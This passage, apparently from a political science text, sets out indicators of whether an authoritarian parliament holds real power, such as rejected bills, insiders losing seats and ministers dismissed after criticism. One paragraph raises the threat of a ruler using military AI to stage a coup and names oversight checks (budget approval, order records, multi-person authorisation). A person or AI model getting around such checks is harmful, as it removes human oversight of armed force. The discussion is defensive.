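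Of these, the fate of government bills is the easiest to count. *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism* distinguishes "reviser" legislatures, which amend and reject significant shares of the government's bills and can block or reverse policies the dictator wants, from "notary" legislatures, which may amend bills but rarely reject them. Rejections are therefore better evidence of influence than amendments, many of which only correct the drafting. A legislature that rejects few bills may still have influence, because a government that expects to lose may withdraw the bill or change it first. An observer should therefore also count withdrawn bills and compare the first published draft with the law that passes. The subject of the change matters too. Kuwait's parliament seldom defeated the ministers, but when it did, the law often involved welfare or social spending.

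When insiders lose seats, as some of the Vietnamese leadership's own candidates did in 2007, it is evidence that voters still have a say. But a ruler may also let a candidate lose to get rid of him. If the loser soon receives an equally good post, the leadership probably wanted him to win.

Dismissals of officials after criticism in parliament are harder to interpret, because a ruler who has already decided to sack a minister can arrange for deputies to attack him first. A dismissal is stronger evidence of parliament's influence if the ruler had recently defended the minister, or if the replacement adopted the policy that deputies had asked for.

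Another sign is whether the ruler still tries to win deputies' votes. Governments that need those votes offer deputies ministries, contracts and roads for their districts, and threaten those who refuse. If a ruler stops doing both while parliament goes on meeting, he has probably stopped caring how it votes. The amount candidates spend to win seats is a less reliable sign, because a seat can be profitable even in a parliament that decides nothing, as it was for Chinese companies.

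When a ruler has AI, the most important question is who can command the automated forces. An observer could ask whether parliament must approve their budget, whether it can see records of the orders they receive, and whether more than one person must authorise their use. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In a dictatorship where one person does, parliament may be able to reject bills only because he has not yet objected.

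These measures are more informative when tracked over time within one country than when compared between countries, because parliaments record their work differently. If rejections, insiders' defeats and payments to deputies all fell in the years after a ruler bought automated weapons, while the number of sessions stayed the same, this would be good evidence that the parliament was becoming a façade. A fall in only one could have many other causes, such as a popular government or a change in the voting rules.
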